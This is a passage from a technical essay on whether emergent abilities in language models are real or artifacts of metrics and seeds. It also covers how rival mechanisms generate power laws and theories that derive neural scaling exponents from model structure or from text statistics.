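The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the ideal ones (one for the right option, zero for the rest), so lower is better. On four-option questions where each option is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model has learned anything about the questions.

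Du and colleagues suspect that LaMDA's smooth progress was largely of this kind. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks that Schaeffer's team plotted, but the calculation relies on a guess about how that team had normalised the scores. The loss on the right answer has a similar problem, because it can fall while the wrong answers also become more probable. For multiple choice, a continuous score therefore also has to compare the right option with the wrong ones, and the plot should mark the value that guessing would give.

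The threshold at a loss of 2.2 is good evidence against the view that scoring explains everything, but it has limits. Scores rose gradually once the loss fell below it, so the curve has a bend rather than a jump. The 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained stayed near chance on these four benchmarks, so the evidence for a bend on them comes from three large runs. Du and colleagues also didn't report continuous scores for the maths problems. And because loss depends on the training text and how the developers split it into tokens, the 2.2 threshold doesn't carry over to other models.

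A threshold in loss explains how an ability could appear at a particular model size without any break in the scaling law. If the loss is E + (N₀/N)^α for a model with N parameters, it reaches a threshold η when N = N₀·(η − E)^(−1/α). This size is hard to forecast because a small change in the threshold can change it a lot. If E is 1.7 and α is 0.34, lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 nearly doubles the size required.

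The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, including some within single training runs.

### When the harsh score is the right one

People who use a model often care about the harsh score, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and they knew of no research on whether human judgements of quality have thresholds.

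A jump in whole-answer accuracy can be real and important even if per-token accuracy rises smoothly. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model, or whether it has become dangerous, should look at the score that matches how the model would be used. But a jump in that score is not evidence that anything inside the network changed abruptly. To forecast the jump, researchers would do better to track per-token accuracy and work out what it implies for whole-answer accuracy.

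### Hundreds of training runs

Plots of ability against scale usually show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed.

Two tasks tested whether a network can handle longer problems than it was trained on. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers and writes out every number from one to the other. It was trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it was trained on problems of up to 35 digits and tested on problems of 40. It wrote the answer backwards, with hints marking each digit's position. Each network size was trained with 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

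At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs handling the longer problems well and others failing. A plot with one run per size therefore depends heavily on luck. On the counting task, seed 93 gave a sudden jump as the networks grew, while seed 205 gave a fairly steady rise on the same data with the same settings. (The numbers 93 and 205 have no special meaning. A seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is really a series of independent draws.)

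Suppose failed runs score 5% and successful ones 85%, and the chance of success rises from 0.4 at one network size to 0.6 at the next. The most common result jumps from 5% to 85%, but the average rises only from 37% to 53%. Someone who trains one network at each size has a 36% chance of getting a failure and then a success, and so seeing an ability "emerge". The addition results were similar, in that the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average among those runs mostly rose gradually.

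The distribution itself changed abruptly at one point. The smallest networks all failed at addition, but at three layers, or two attention heads per layer in the experiments that varied width, a separate cluster of highly successful runs appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a plot with one run per size would probably overestimate that minimum. In the counting task, one-layer networks never handled the longer sequences, however wide they were, even though they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

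Since these results were scored by exact matching, the scoring could have produced the clusters. To check, Zhao and colleagues took the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over all the answers. This error score changes continuously as the network's predictions change. They used the worst token because mistakes were so rare that an ordinary average would have hidden them. The two clusters remained, although in the counting task the failed runs formed a broad hump.

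The counting task also produced an odd curve in which average accuracy fell and then rose again as the networks got wider. Among runs with over 50% accuracy, the average rose throughout. Where the overall average fell, wider networks succeeded less often, but the successful ones were no less accurate.

Scores can still vary widely between training runs when networks are larger. In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary verb. With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different results. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because the networks had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

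### The experiment on Qwen2.5

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be extremely expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of models already trained by Alibaba. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They describe 80 such reinitialisations per mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the larger model's runs across mixtures.

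When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because they failed to produce an answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. When the share exceeded 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. The model with 1.5 billion parameters already scored in that range with the 10% mixture.

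The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers. Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the results and the closest distribution with a single peak. For the smaller model on the 10% mixture, a gap as large as the one observed would occur less than 0.1% of the time if there were only one peak. The ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak across 80 seeds, so general training noise doesn't explain the clusters.

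This experiment shows that copies of one language model can end up in distinct groups after the same further training, but not how often full pretraining would produce such groups. All the copies inherited the same lower layers, which may make them more alike than independently trained models. The further training was also short, so some of the copies that failed might have succeeded with more of it. The groups differed mainly in answer format, which the original model knew before the researchers damaged it, so the experiment leaves open whether a model acquires new knowledge or reasoning by chance.

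The evidence from full pretraining is more reassuring but not decisive. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty full runs and finds that task performance is largely stable across seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three full runs had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks. But an average over many tasks can hide a split between runs on one of them. On a separate grammar test, the three baseline runs spread over 1.6 points, and the measured effect of the new training method ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

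The effect of the random seed also seems to depend on model size. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to each next token. The larger models' predictions moved apart for a time and then became more alike again late in training, while the smaller models' predictions never did. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much the seed matters in large ones.

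### Predicting task scores from the loss

If loss reliably predicted task scores, sudden gains would be much less surprising. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or rose suddenly.

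The trend could also depend on choices that look minor. Researchers compare models trained on different text by measuring their loss on the same text. On one question-answering task, changing that shared text from web pages to code reversed which training data appeared better. A common-sense test gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, and the two studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. Another task seemed to have no trend because the models in one study covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 61% may therefore be due to poor measurement rather than erratic models, and Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice.

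Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predict accuracy Q directly from training computation C, without first predicting the loss, using −ln Q = A/C^α. If each tenfold increase in computation halves −ln Q, accuracy that starts at 1% rises to 10%, 32%, 56% and then 75%. A power law with no threshold can therefore produce what looks like a sudden gain. The formula is the same one Schaeffer and colleagues derived for whole-answer accuracy, except that it uses computation instead of parameters.

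They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over 12 benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, although it was 5.6 points on a set of maths problems. However, the fit left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those results were too noisy. The method therefore predicts how an ability grows once it has appeared, but it has not been shown to predict when a flat score will start to rise, which was the original puzzle.

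Another approach is to change the task score. For tasks on which smaller models score near zero, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) replaces accuracy with the loss on the correct answer. Runs of every size then fall on a single curve when this loss is plotted against the general loss. This makes progress visible much earlier, though Du's objection applies: the probability a model gives the right answer can rise without exceeding the probability it gives wrong ones.

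Loss is least reliable for comparing models trained in different ways or predicting individual results. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models with similar loss sometimes differ on reasoning tasks after further training, and that a model with lower loss can do worse. This is compatible with Du's finding, which concerned models without such further training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), predicting task success from training loss scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A predictor that used the network's internal activity scored 0.79.

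### Four checks, in order

The first two checks below need no new training, so it makes sense to do them before the more expensive ones.

1. **Change the metric.** Score the same outputs in a way that gives partial credit, and mark the level of guessing. If the jump disappears, the scoring probably produced it. It also helps to separate easy questions from hard ones, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends, because mixing them can create a misleading threshold.

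2. **Add test items.** A score of zero on a short test says little. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model with a true accuracy of 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 questions.

3. **Repeat the training with other seeds.** Plot every run as well as the average, since an average can't reveal two clusters. Three runs are rarely enough: if one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed about half the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

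4. **Add sizes between the two points.** In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, the big gain in arithmetic came between 13 and 175 billion parameters, with no model in between. If intermediate models fill in a gradual slope, the jump came from the spacing. If the whole rise stays within a narrow range of sizes, the case for a real threshold is stronger. Researchers should also tune the training settings at each size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that models with a few million parameters were so sensitive to settings such as the learning rate that no scaling law was visible after trying four combinations per size, while 256 combinations gave an accurate one. A small model that seems to lack an ability may just have been trained badly.

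## Finding other processes that would produce the same power law

A power law that passes every test of fit can still have any of several causes, because power laws are easy to generate and the processes that generate them can have almost nothing in common. Johnston's *Pondering the power law* describes the contrary reasoning that if earthquakes and measles outbreaks follow the same power law, something about the dynamics behind them must be similar. This reasoning fails in general, though it has worked well for phase transitions, where very different materials do behave alike.

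### Growth that favours the large

One of the oldest derivations comes from botany. In 1922 Willis and Yule reported that the number of species per genus of flowering plant follows a power law, and three years later Yule proposed a reason. If every species is equally likely to split in two, a genus with ten species gains new ones ten times as fast as a genus with one. Now and then a new species is different enough to found a genus of its own. Say this happens once for every m species that join existing genera. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review by the physicist Mark Newman, gives a modern version of the derivation, in which the share of genera with k species settles down to

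p_k = p_(k−1) · (k − 1)/(k + 1 + 1/m).

For large k the fraction is close to 1 − (2 + 1/m)/k, and a quantity that shrinks by a proportion α/k at each step falls as k^(−α). The exponent is therefore 2 + 1/m. Flowering plants have about three species per genus, so m is about 2 and the predicted exponent is 2.5, which matches the 2.5 ± 0.1 that Willis and Yule had measured.

Newman thinks this agreement is probably luck, because nothing in Yule's model ever goes extinct. So a model can get the exponent right while leaving out something as important as extinction.

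Herbert Simon extended the argument in 1955 to word frequencies, city populations and incomes. Preferential attachment, Barabási and Albert's theory that new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, is another version. In the general form, objects gain links in proportion to the number they already have plus a constant c. If new objects start with no links and m links arrive for each new object, the exponent is 2 + c/m. Barabási and Albert's model sets c equal to m, which gives 3. Links to websites have an exponent of about 2.2, which the general form matches if c is 0.2m. The general form can match any exponent above 2, so a match is weak evidence for it.

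### Growth at random rates

Many things grow or shrink by a random percentage at each step. The logarithm of their size is a sum of random numbers, which tends towards a bell curve, so the size tends towards a lognormal. Mitzenmacher's *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* describes two small changes that turn this lognormal into a power law.

Random proportional changes can produce a power law when there is a minimum value. In a model of incomes that David Champernowne published shortly before Simon's work, nobody can fall below a minimum income. Suppose that each year a third of people double their income and the income of the other two thirds halves, except that people already in the lowest class stay there. In the long run, half the population is in the lowest class, a quarter in the next, an eighth in the one after that, and so on. Each step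 up doubles the income and halves the number of people who have at least that much, so the share with an income of at least x is the minimum divided by x, which is a power law with α = 2. Without the minimum, the same rule gives a lognormal.

The other change is to stop the growth at random times. Suppose all accounts on a website grow at the same rate b, so that an account's size after time t is e^(bt), and an account is still active after time t with probability e^(−at). An account exceeds size x only if it stays active longer than (ln x)/b, which has probability x^(−a/b). If accounts grow by 2% a day and 3% of them stop each day, α = 1 + a/b is about 2.5. Large accounts have no advantage here, and the accounts don't affect one another.

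These results help explain why people in so many fields have argued over whether their data follow a lognormal distribution or a power law. A seemingly trivial detail, such as whether there is a minimum value, can determine which distribution appears.

### Typing at random

Word frequency in *Moby Dick*, the one power law that Clauset and colleagues rated as good, has at least three explanations. Simon proposed that writers tend to reuse words they have already used often. Benoit Mandelbrot proposed that languages convey as much information as possible for a given effort. If the effort of using a word grows with the logarithm of its rank, the most efficient language has word frequencies that fall exponentially with effort, and therefore as a power of rank. Simon and Mandelbrot attacked each other's models in a series of journal notes.

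George Miller showed that a monkey at a typewriter would produce the same power law. Suppose the monkey hits the space bar a fifth of the time and otherwise picks one of 26 letters at random. Each extra letter makes a given word 32.5 times rarer, since the chance of typing a given letter is 0.8/26. It also multiplies the number of possible words by 26, so the word ranks about 26 times lower. Frequency therefore falls as rank to the power −(ln 32.5)/(ln 26), or about −1.07. The corresponding α is 1.94, and Clauset and colleagues estimated 1.95 ± 0.02 for *Moby Dick*.

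Miller showed that typing at random produces a power law in word frequencies, but Herman Melville didn't write Moby-Dick that way. The random-typing model also requires the number of distinct words to grow exponentially with their length, and in the novel it plainly doesn't. Mitzenmacher takes Miller's result as a warning that finding a compelling mechanism for a power law doesn't rule out other, perhaps simpler, ones.

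### Two theories of forest fires

One theory attributes the power law for fires to careful design, while another attributes it to the absence of any design.

The design theory is *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by Jean Carlson and John Doyle. A forester who wants as much timber as possible might plant trees in blocks separated by firebreaks. A fire burns the whole block in which it starts, so if sparks land at a rate p per unit of area, blocks of area s lose timber in proportion to p·s. Smaller blocks need more land for firebreaks, in proportion to 1/√s. Minimising the total loss, p·s + c/√s, gives a best block size proportional to p^(−2/3), so where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best blocks are 100 times larger.

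Now suppose that sparks become exponentially rarer with distance from a road. The chance that a fire starts beyond a given distance is then proportional to p at that distance, and hence to s^(−3/2). Fire sizes therefore follow a power law with α = 2.5. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* solves this simplified version of the model analytically. It also considers a forester who is especially keen to avoid enormous fires. This aversion breaks the power law and makes the largest fires much rarer, so here the theory predicts the effect of an intervention.

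The rival theory starts from a grid in which each square contains a tree with probability p. When p is small, neighbouring trees form small clusters. When p passes about 0.593, one cluster spans the grid. Exactly at this threshold, the average cluster size on an infinite grid is infinite, so there is no typical size, and the distribution of large clusters has the same shape at every scale. If P(s) is the distribution of large cluster sizes, then P(bs) = g(b)·P(s) for every scale factor b, and only a power law has this property.

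A real forest is unlikely to sit exactly at such a threshold by coincidence. In the theory of self-organised criticality, it gets there by itself. Trees grow at random until a spanning cluster forms, lightning burns the cluster down, and the forest hovers around the threshold indefinitely. The sizes of fires then follow a power law although nobody planned anything. (For real forest fires, a power law with a cut-off fits better than a pure one, but a fire can't be larger than its forest, so both theories allow for a cut-off.)

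### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

A power law can also come from averaging over cases that don't follow one. The best example in AI comes from letting a language model try a problem many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On 128 problems from the mathematics dataset MATH, Pythia-160M, a small model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

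For most of the models and tasks tested, the negative logarithm of the share of problems solved fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts, k. When nearly all problems are solved, this quantity is close to the share still unsolved. If 99% are solved, for example, it is 0.01005 and the unsolved share is 0.01. So the unsolved share also falls roughly as a power law when k is large. The fit was not always good, and one curve for formal mathematics problems departed noticeably from a power law.

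Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average failure rate across problems in this result follows a power law, even though the failure rate on each problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem at each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k.

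The average chance of failing all k attempts depends on how the success chance p varies between problems. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is the integral of (1 − p)^k over p, which is 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts | Chance that a problem with p = 0.01 is still unsolved | Average failure if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |

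After 1,000 attempts, the model has almost certainly solved any problem with a success chance of 0.01. Problems with a chance below 0.001 make up only a thousandth of the set but contribute about 63% of the average failure rate. With more attempts the model solves most of these too, and the remaining failures come mostly from even harder problems. The average failure rate therefore falls much more slowly than the rate for each problem, which falls exponentially.

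Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of success chances near zero is C·p^(b−1), then for large k the average failure is approximately C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the proof in a few lines. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and substituting z for kp turns the integral for the average failure into k^(−b) times a constant. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law with exponent b requires a density of this form.

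An even spread has b = 1, so cutting failure tenfold takes ten times as many attempts. If b is 0.5, very hard problems are more common and the same cut takes 100 times as many. Any density that is finite and above zero at p = 0 gives b = 1, so only other exponents need a special explanation. If very hard problems are rare enough, there is no power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that average failure falls faster than any power of k when the density near zero is below C·exp(−c/p^a) for some positive c and a.

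Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on Brown's data for the Pythia family of models and the 128 MATH problems. On each problem, failure fell exponentially, as expected. The distribution they fitted to the models' success rates on single attempts had roughly the power-law shape near zero that the theorem requires. The exponent they derived from this distribution was close to the one they got by fitting a line to the average curve.

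This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both exponents come from the same counts of right and wrong answers. The exponential curves were also more or less bound to appear, since Brown's team made the attempts independent. But the explanation is secure for the same reason, because it follows from independence and the spread of difficulty, however the model works inside. It also predicts that removing the hardest 1% of problems from the evenly spread set would cut average failure after 1,000 attempts from one in 1,000 to about four in 100 million, without any change to the model.

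A set of only 128 problems can't produce a power law forever. With enough attempts, the hardest problem the model can solve dominates the average, which then falls exponentially. If the model has no chance of solving some problem, the average levels off instead. Pythia-160M still failed on 43% of the problems after 10,000 attempts, so it may not have reached the range where the theorem applies.

### Forecasting from the distribution of difficulty

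The theorem also gives researchers a better way to estimate the exponent. They usually fit a line to the average curve on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the number of successes on each problem and calculate the average curve from it. A problem with no successes in 1,000 attempts still helps, because its success chance is probably below about one in 1,000. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual one or, equivalently, needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. The true exponent for the real data was unknown, so they could only check that the two methods agreed.

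Forecasts of the failure rate after more attempts than were measured depend heavily on the assumed distribution of success chances. Suppose a model tries each problem once and solves half of them. A second attempt will leave a quarter of the problems unsolved if every problem has a success chance of 0.5, but half unsolved if the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The data from one attempt can't distinguish these cases, however many problems there are. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows more generally that n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of the success chance p (the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ), so they only partly determine the failure rate after more than n attempts.

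That is a serious limitation because the theorem concerns chances of success close to zero, where the data are least informative. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes making most of the attempts on the hardest problems. This extends the range that researchers can measure, but any finite number of attempts leaves some of the tail unobserved.

The larger open question is why difficulty is distributed this way. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and publish results that look like power laws. They tested neither suggestion. Scoring may also matter. The MATH results count only the final answer, and a weak model can occasionally guess a small whole number, so its success rate may partly reflect how easy each answer is to guess.

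Explaining the average therefore requires explaining the mix of problems rather than the model's repeated attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that sums of different curves might also help explain neural scaling laws, but for those laws the idea has much less support and there are several competing explanations.

### Asking for a mechanism as well as a fit

In 2012, the applied mathematicians Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argued in *Science* that a useful power law needs both statistical support and a mechanism, and that most reported ones lack at least one. They wrote, in a line Johnston quotes, that even the statistically successful ones "offer little more than anecdotal value". Their main exception was the relation between an animal's size and its metabolic rate, which holds from bacteria to whales and has a theory behind it.

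As a rule of thumb, they asked for a roughly straight line over at least a hundredfold range on both axes. The Pythia-160M result doesn't meet this standard. The number of attempts covers a 10,000-fold range, but minus the logarithm of the share solved falls only roughly tenfold, from about 5.9 to 0.56. The curve does have a good explanation, which many famous power laws with longer ranges lack.

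Adding up many heavy-tailed quantities produces a power law only if the quantities have infinite variance and their own tails are already close to a power law. Lognormals are heavy-tailed, but the sum of enough independent lognormals approaches a bell curve. Stumpf and Porter overstate their case when they say that such sums generally produce a power law, much as sums of ordinary quantities produce a bell curve.

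Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, made a related criticism of scale-free networks in 2005. Power laws in the degrees of very different networks had led many researchers to conclude that complex systems share a universal architecture. Keller replied that such distributions are neither special nor a sign of common architecture, because many mechanisms generate them easily. Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) explains that power laws appealed to researchers early on partly because purely random networks don't have them. But ruling out pure randomness doesn't show which other process produced the power law.

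The economist Robin Hanson defended power laws in *Rah Power Laws*. Stumpf and Porter had written that the overwhelming majority of reported power laws failed statistical testing, citing Clauset and colleagues. Hanson checked that work and counted only three of 25 datasets with less than moderate support for a power law, and no other model fit any of those three significantly better. He called this resounding support.

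The table in Clauset and colleagues' paper supports neither side. Of the 24 datasets, they rate support for a power law as good in one, moderate in ten and absent in three. In the other ten, a power law with a cut-off fits better than a pure one. Hanson is right about the three without support, and right that most of the datasets didn't fail, since the test rejected a pure power law in only seven. But he counts the ten cut-off cases as successes, although the test rejected a pure power law in four of them. A pure power law is a reasonable description of the 11 datasets with good or moderate support, but other distributions are also plausible for the ten with moderate support.

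Cosma Shalizi, one of Clauset's co-authors, replied that the cut-off matters because it removes the gigantic events that make power laws alarming. (He counted ten such cases out of twelve, but the published table has ten out of 24.) Hanson agreed that this reduces worst-case fears. They discussed only how well power laws fit the data, and even if every dataset had passed, Hanson's count would not show what mechanism produced the pattern.

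### Looking beyond the exponent

When several processes can produce the same power law, researchers can better choose between them by listing them and finding another effect that would differ between them. Measuring the exponent more precisely rarely helps.

Research on the internet's physical network shows how well this can work. Some network scientists concluded from a power law in the number of connections per router that the internet had grown by preferential attachment. If so, it would have highly connected hubs at its centre, and an attack on a few of them would break it apart. Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019), in *Lessons from "A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet's router-level topology"*, recall helping to refute this. They had drawn five networks in which each node had exactly as many connections as its counterpart in the others. Some had hubs at the centre,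 while others had them at the edge, where losing one would do only local damage.

Engineering limits distinguished these networks when the degree distribution couldn't. A router can have a few fast connections or many slow ones, so a hub at the centre would be a bottleneck. The networks grown by preferential attachment could carry only about a hundredth of the traffic of the designed ones. The designed networks, with hubs at the edge and fast links at the core, resembled those that internet providers ran. This comparison didn't require settling the dispute over whether the connections truly followed a power law.

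The two theories of forest fires also differ in testable ways. According to *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011), an optimised forest has a high density of trees, a high yield and very unevenly arranged firebreaks, whereas a self-organised forest looks much the same everywhere. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* adds that optimised systems cope well with the hazards their designers planned for and badly with others. Moving the sparks to an area where fires had been rare should therefore cause far more damage in an optimised forest than in a self-organised one.

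The derivations above suggest similar checks for other cases:

| Process | Something to check besides the exponent |
|---|---|
| Preferential attachment | Large items gain more because they are large, so raising an item's count artificially speeds up its later growth |
| Random growth with a floor | Items rise and fall, and the power law disappears if the floor does |
| Random stopping | Items of the same age don't follow a power law |
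| Random typing | The number of distinct words grows exponentially with their length |
| Optimisation | Performance is close to the best possible under expected conditions and poor under others |
| Critical point | Moving the control parameter away from the threshold destroys the power law, unless the system returns there by itself |
| Mixture | Each component follows a different curve when measured alone |

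Most of these checks need more than a list of final sizes. If a few AI agents receive most of the replies on a website, the final totals could look the same under preferential attachment, random growth with a floor, or random stopping. To find out what produced them, researchers would need to record when each agent joined and how its replies built up. Ideally they would also give some randomly chosen agents extra replies and see whether those agents then attract more.

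## Comparing rival explanations of neural scaling laws

Most explanations of neural scaling laws start from the training data. Text contains many power laws, such as the one for word frequencies, and many theorists think the loss inherits its power law from them. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes this as a leading hypothesis. But some researchers have recently derived power laws from the way networks store information and learn, without assuming any in the data.

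The disagreement matters in practice. If the data determines the exponent, better data could make the reducible loss fall faster as training scales up. If the network determines it, better data would lower the loss curve without making it steeper.

### Learning the most common skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a language model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, such as continuing a numbered list. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. Suppose the k-th most common skill helps with a share p_k of all tokens, where p_k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Suppose also that the average loss on those tokens is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has the loss

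L = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to a constant times n^(−α). So the reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the skills the model still lacks.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the exponent for model size is α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill. A training set of D tokens contains about D·p_k examples of skill k, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). If α is 0.4, the exponent is 0.4 for model size and about 0.29 for data.

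They tested this on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to work out whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly and roughly as predicted. This shows how a smooth scaling law can coexist with sudden gains in ability, but the researchers built the data to satisfy their assumptions.

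The evidence from real text is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters mattered for each prediction. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall as a power of their rank. The loss of the Pythia models implied a slope of −1.08. The researchers measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with any loss exponent α from about 0.04 to 0.44. The predicted slope also relied on an α of 0.083 from a fit that left out irreducible loss, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that including it nearly doubles the exponent.

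The Chinchilla runs provide another check on the simplest version of the theory, in which the exponent for data, α/(α+1), is always smaller than the exponent for model size, α. The data exponent was smaller in the original Chinchilla fit, but in the corrected fit it was slightly larger, at 0.366, whereas the theory would give 0.258. This version of the theory therefore agreed better with the faulty fit than with the corrected one.

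Michaud and colleagues consider discreteness their riskiest assumption. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes, which they can explain only by supposing that several skills contribute to each prediction. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) supports discreteness by connecting stepwise learning of individual tokens to smooth loss curves in large modern models. But steps alone wouldn't confirm that skill frequencies follow a power law, and the theory's exponent depends on that power law.

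### Dimensions and spectra

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a more geometric theory. Each training example may consist of thousands of numbers, but the examples might all lie near a surface, or manifold, with only d dimensions. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples then takes 2^d times as many examples. If a network's error falls as some power of that distance, it also falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent proportional to 1/d. Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of tokens have no obvious manifold.

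Other theories study kernel methods, which make predictions by combining a fixed set of features. These methods learn the strong features first, so a power law in the features' strengths can produce a power law in the loss. But *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) shows that it doesn't always. In one example, the strengths follow an exact power law, but the part of the answer that depends on each feature shrinks exponentially from one feature to the next, so the loss from the unlearned features falls faster than any power law. In other examples, the loss follows a power law over some range even though the strengths don't.

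A power law somewhere in the data is therefore weak evidence about the loss. To explain the loss, the power law has to be in what the model needs to learn and in the order in which the model learns it. Language models also learn their own features during training, so results for fixed features may not apply to them.

### Deriving the exponent from measurements of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers the best theory on the data side. It calculates the exponent from two properties of the text, without fitting anything to the scaling curve.

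Their idea is that more data lets a model make use of words further back. Let H_n be the conditional entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, which is the lowest average loss any model could reach with that much context. H_n falls as n grows, since earlier words provide extra clues. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its limit as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

Distant tokens give only faint clues, and a model can learn these only if the training data show them clearly. To measure the clues at distance n, the researchers take every pair of tokens and calculate how often the two occur n places apart, minus how often they would do so by chance. They put the differences in a matrix and use its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in it. This falls roughly as n^(−β). (This β has nothing to do with the Chinchilla exponent of the same name.)

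In a sample of D tokens, the random error in these frequencies is about D^(−1/2). The pattern at distance n stands out from the noise only while n^(−β) is larger than about D^(−1/2), so the furthest useful distance is

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

If the model uses everything within that distance well and nothing beyond it, its loss is about H_n at n = n*. Therefore

L − H_∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)),

and the exponent for data is α_D = γ/(2β).

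They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles.

| Quantity | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, first 5 points of the curve (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
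| Observed, longest fit (12 and 8 points) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

With the TinyStories values, doubling the useful distance takes about 3.4 times as much data and cuts the reducible loss by about 20%.

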